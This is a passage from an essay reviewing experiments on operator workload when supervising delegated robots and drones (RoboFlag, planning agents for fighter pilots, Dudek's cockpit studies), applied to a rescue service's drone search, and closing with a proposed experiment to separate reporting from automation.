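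Players rated their workload significantly higher with eight robots than with four. They also rated it higher when they had only waypoints than when they had plays, which is the most direct evidence in these experiments that delegating larger tasks lowers workload. But in the second experiment, having both kinds of command improved performance while adding a little work, because players also had to choose how to delegate.

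The small rise in workload may well be worthwhile, since a coordinator would probably accept being slightly busier to find the walker sooner. In that case, the benefit of flexibility is a better search rather than lighter work for the service.

The result with eight robots is hard to interpret because the teams were always equal, so players who supervised eight robots also faced eight opponents. The benefit of flexibility may have disappeared because they had too many robots to manage, or because the game had become harder. The coordinator has no opponent reacting to her drones, so she would probably have to revise her orders less often than a RoboFlag player. She might therefore benefit from flexible control with more than four drones, but we can't tell from the RoboFlag results.

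Freedy, Weltman and colleagues, including Parasuraman, were also cautious when they proposed a delegation interface for army robots in *Adaptive Delegation Interfaces (ADI) for Improved Situation Awareness and Reduction of Workload* (2007). They considered RoboFlag a fairly simple task that had only partly validated the idea, and said there was little research on supervising unmanned vehicles. They named increased or unbalanced workload and long switching times between tasks as possible problems. They planned to include an obstacle in the road, a loss of communication and a mechanical failure in their own tests.

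A test can measure switching time by logging when the coordinator finishes with drone 1 and when she gives drone 2 its first correct command. If drone 2 has been waiting the whole time, the gap is how long she takes to notice it and remember what it was doing. If she switches 40 times in a 40-minute mission and a good progress state cuts the gap from 12 seconds to 7, she would save 200 seconds.

### A simulated operator

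Furukawa tested whether the demands of managing a flexible interface could explain why its benefit disappeared with eight robots. He simulated a player who repeatedly recognises the situation, makes a decision and carries it out. For each step, the program drew a random duration and assigned a load on vision, hearing, thinking, movement and speech, then added up the load over 60 seconds of play. Furukawa ran the simulation 1,000 times for each of the eight interfaces with four robots, and another 1,000 times for each with eight robots.

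He had to assume how often the player would need to intervene. For the interfaces where players could select a group of robots, he used these probabilities:

| Type of command | Four robots | Eight robots |
|---|---|---|
| Waypoints | 20% | 40% |
| Plays | 10% | 20% |
| Superplays | 5% | 10% |

He also assumed that a decision takes longer when there are more options.

The simulated workload was higher with eight robots, and generally higher with waypoints alone than with plays. It was also high in the most flexible interface, particularly with eight robots. For one waypoint interface, which sent all the robots to the same point, the simulated workload was much lower than players had reported. Furukawa had assumed that players who commanded all the robots at once would intervene a quarter less often. When he removed that assumption, the simulation matched the players' ratings better.

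This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Furukawa assumed that waypoints need twice as many interventions as plays and that more options slow decisions. Both assumptions push the simulated workload up for waypoints and the most flexible interface. He also adjusted the model after comparing it with the ratings it was meant to explain. The simulation therefore shows that the extra work of choosing could explain the result with eight robots, but it does not rule out other explanations, such as the extra opponents. A stricter test would measure how often people intervene and how long they take to decide, then use those measurements to predict the workload of an untested interface.

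Furukawa acknowledges that the model is not very realistic and recommends the method for preliminary design. If the rescue service had ten possible map displays, for example, it could use a simulation to help choose two to test with real coordinators.

### Fighter pilots with a planning agent

*Experimental evaluation of tasking and teaming design patterns for human delegation* (Heilemann, Lindner and Schulte, 2021) tested a planning agent with eight German Air Force pilots in a simulator. Each pilot commanded three drones from a fighter cockpit. In two missions, the pilots fitted each task into the drones' schedule themselves. In two others, they could let the agent schedule a task entirely, or specify the drone, the task's place in the queue or an exact time and leave the rest to the agent.

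Heilemann and colleagues call the first arrangement manual, but the drones flew themselves in both. The study therefore compares two amounts of help with planning and can't show whether delegation is easier than flying by hand.

The pilots delegated a task an average of 0.9 seconds faster with the agent. The analysis covers 417 delegations in 32 missions, or about 13 per mission, so they saved about 12 seconds per mission. The true saving was probably larger, because Heilemann and colleagues left out every delegation that took more than 20 seconds, and far more of those occurred without the agent. Many of the excluded delegations involved tasks that affected the timing of other tasks, and delegating such tasks was clearly faster with the agent. But the main test treats the 417 delegations as independent, although each pilot made about 52 of them, so the 0.9-second saving looks more certain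 than it is.

The agent saved more time on tasks for several drones. When pilots gave the team one task and let the agent divide it up, they were 9.5 seconds faster on average than when they delegated each part themselves. They used such team tasks in 81 percent of the situations that called for them. Pilots reassigned only nine of the 105 smaller tasks that the agent handed out this way. In all nine cases, the agent had given the task to the pilot's own aircraft and the pilot did not want to do it.

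A planner that treats the operator as one more vehicle can shorten the mission by giving her work. If the coordinator's software proposed that she fly sector 6 by joystick while the drones searched the rest, the search might finish sooner, but her workload would rise. The planner needs a rule against assigning her tasks without her agreement.

Pilots seem to have found planning mistakes sooner with the agent, the opposite of what Heilemann and colleagues expected. They needed about 20 seconds to find and correct a mistake with the agent and about 180 seconds without it, though there were only five mistakes in all. The agent had pointed the conflicts out directly. A warning might have saved as much time for pilots who planned by hand, so the difference may have come from the agent's reporting and not from its planning.

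These results don't include workload scores. Heilemann and colleagues inferred that the pilots were not overtaxed because the pilots often chose a task's exact place in the queue when they could have left everything to the agent. But pilots under pressure may not leave more to the agent. Dudek suspects that a high workload may stop them from considering other ways to delegate, so they keep using the same method.

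In a second experiment, the same pilots flew six full missions at three levels of difficulty, some with a swarm of drones that they could command as a single unit. None felt overwhelmed, and they said they would be willing to work with such a system. Delegating and monitoring took about as much effort with a swarm as without one. Heilemann and colleagues count this as support for their hypothesis that the make-up of the team affects workload, but similar effort seems to be evidence against it. They also report that trust kept monitoring to a minimum, while following the drones and the enemy took up much of the pilots' time. The pilots may have spent little time checking the drones' work and a lot of time keeping track of the battle. If so, faster delegation would affect only a small part of their workload.

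### Two tests of a whole system

Dudek tested his complete cockpit system in two studies with fighter pilots, again with three drones per pilot. In the first, ten pilots flew a mission against two missile launchers and then supported troops on the ground. Afterwards, Dudek replayed the mission with each pilot, stopping at various points to ask what the pilot had been trying to do. He then judged whether the pilot had used the system's functions appropriately.

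| Judgement | Cases |
|---|---|
| Correct use | 178 |
| Use that did not serve the pilot's purpose | 39 |
| Failure to use a suitable function | 22 |
| Use for something the designers had not intended | 2 |

Correct use makes up 74 percent of the cases, but the true share is higher because Dudek counted several correct uses in a row as one case.

The 39 unsuitable uses show where delegation creates work. In 16 of them, the pilot accepted a standard height that was above the clouds, so the drone could not take usable pictures. In nine, the planner chose a different aircraft from the one the pilot intended, and in five of those it chose the pilot's own. In these 25 cases, the pilot had left a choice to the system. Only seven cases were slips such as pressing the wrong button. If the "Search sector" play used a standard height above the clouds, the coordinator would save a minute of entering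 settings but then need a second flight below them. The time formula would count that flight as repair.

The pilots also gave orders simply to position their drones in 56 of the 178 correct cases. Some were preparing for the next task or moving a drone out of danger, while others were making up for poor behaviour by the drones. These orders would all look the same in a log of interaction time, although only the last kind is extra work caused by unreliable automation. Dudek could tell them apart because he asked the pilots. The rescue service could replay part of each test mission with the coordinator to find out why each order was given.

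In the second study, six pilots flew a similar mission and filled in questionnaires. They liked the range of tasks they could delegate, the icons showing each drone's current action and the spoken messages, although some found the spoken messages too frequent. They gave middling ratings to the written messages on the map. They disagreed about the drones' questions, and most wanted more control over when to answer. They were also less satisfied with the drones' tactical behaviour. For example, one drone flew into range of an air-defence site to attack an enemy aircraft.

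Neither study compared the system with manual control or measured how workload changed. The studies show that trained pilots could use the system and mostly liked it, but pilots can like a system for reasons other than saved effort, such as finding it interesting or getting better results.

### When no play fits

A designer tests plays in the situations they were made for, so the results tend to be favourable. Suppose a walker in sector 2 hears a dog barking somewhere along a stream. The coordinator wants a drone to follow the stream slowly and stop at every bend, but her only play covers an area in straight strips. She could draw a narrow sector around the stream and accept poor pictures, or set the waypoints herself.

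Dudek's first study contains a few such cases. One pilot steered a drone from point to point to take pictures because the system would not accept a reconnaissance task in that situation. In four cases, pilots chose not to delegate because they thought operating the sensors themselves would be quicker than waiting for a drone to fly to the target. Flexibility saved work here, since a system with only prepared tasks would have left the pilots no alternative.

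Whether a play saves time overall depends on how often it fits. Suppose it saves the coordinator 60 seconds when it fits, but when it doesn't, she loses 90 seconds calling it, noticing the mistake, cancelling it and starting again. The play then saves time only if it fits in more than 90 ÷ (60 + 90), or 60 percent, of the cases in which she calls it. If she learned to spot a bad fit before calling the play, and so lost only 15 seconds, it would save time if it fit in more than 20 percent of the cases in which she considered it.

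Training affects this result. A coordinator who has practised only with plays may be slow with waypoints, or may keep using a play that usually works even when it fits the mission badly. The service should therefore include in the test at least one mission that none of its plays fits, and give all coordinators equal practice with waypoints beforehand.

### Limits of the evidence

These studies give some support to the claim that plays are less demanding than waypoints, but much less to the broader claim that operators have a lower workload when they delegate work and follow it through reports than when they do it themselves.

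The samples of experts are small. The cockpit studies used eight, ten and six pilots, all in simulators at the same university in Munich. With eight people, a comparison of two conditions has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about 23 points on NASA-TLX, if the differences between each person's two ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points. The typical ratings for Dudek's three ways of giving tasks were at most 5.5 points apart. An experiment with eight people could easily miss a reduction in workload that a coordinator would welcome.

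Simulators also leave out some of what makes the work hard. Dudek's pilots said that the simulation had too little uncertainty, the enemy aircraft were too harmless, and the pilots knew too much about the situation in advance. Drones need less supervision when there are fewer surprises, so the tests may underestimate the workload of a real mission. But they could also overestimate the workload, because an unfamiliar system probably takes more effort in the first few days than after a year.

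Most of the agents were more dependable than real ones are likely to be. Heilemann and colleagues recommend that future studies build failures into both the planner and the drones. The problems in Dudek's first study, such as the standard height above the clouds, were useful because nobody had planned them.

The sessions were short too. Dudek's ten pilots trained for two days, then had a 30-minute practice mission before the test. That is enough to learn the controls, but an experiment lasting a few days cannot show whether people stop checking after months of accurate reports. The rescue service could test this by repeating its seventh mission, with new faults, after coordinators have used the drones for six months.

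Few experiments test the effects of reporting and automation separately. The RoboFlag experiments varied which commands people could give, and Rudnick and Schulte varied how much access pilots had to a drone's lower-level functions. Denk and colleagues varied only feedback, but they used a single kind of high-level command, so their experiment cannot show whether reports matter more when the agent does more of the work. The planning agent in Munich both took over scheduling and warned of conflicts, so if workload falls, researchers cannot tell which change was responsible.

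### Separating reports from automation

To separate the effects of delegation and reporting, an experiment has to vary each one independently. The drones could either wait for the coordinator's approval before each strip or search a whole sector alone. In both cases, they could send her either minimal or full reports. Minimal reports would give only each drone's position and a notice when it finishes. Full reports would add progress states, problem reports and a result report with evidence. The map, cameras and autopilot would be the same in all four combinations, and the coordinator could open the live video or the log at any time. An eye tracker would show whether full reports lead her to watch the drones less.

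Invented NASA-TLX averages show how to read the result:

| | Minimal reports | Full reports |
|---|---|---|
| Approves each strip | 60 | 58 |
| Assigns whole sectors | 50 | 38 |

Comparing only the top left and bottom right cells would show a fall of 22 points, which researchers might attribute entirely to delegation. In the full table, assigning sectors lowers workload by 10 points without better reports, and better reports lower it by 2 points without more delegation. The other 10 points appear only when the coordinator has both. If the results looked like this, the service would gain little from giving the drones more authority unless it also improved their reports.

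Each coordinator would do two 40-minute missions in each combination, for a total of eight missions over two days. The order of the combinations should vary from person to person. The last mission should include a false notice that a drone has finished its sector. Since this notice appears in both kinds of report, the experiment can show whether full reports help coordinators catch the mistake or make them more likely to believe it.

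With the same standard deviation of 20 points, detecting a 10-point difference between two of the combinations would take about 34 people. Detecting that reports help 10 points more when the drones search whole sectors would take about 65, because a difference between two differences varies more. Few rescue services have 65 coordinators, so the researchers could train volunteers for the main experiment, then repeat the two sector-assignment conditions with a dozen experienced coordinators to see whether the effect goes in the same direction.
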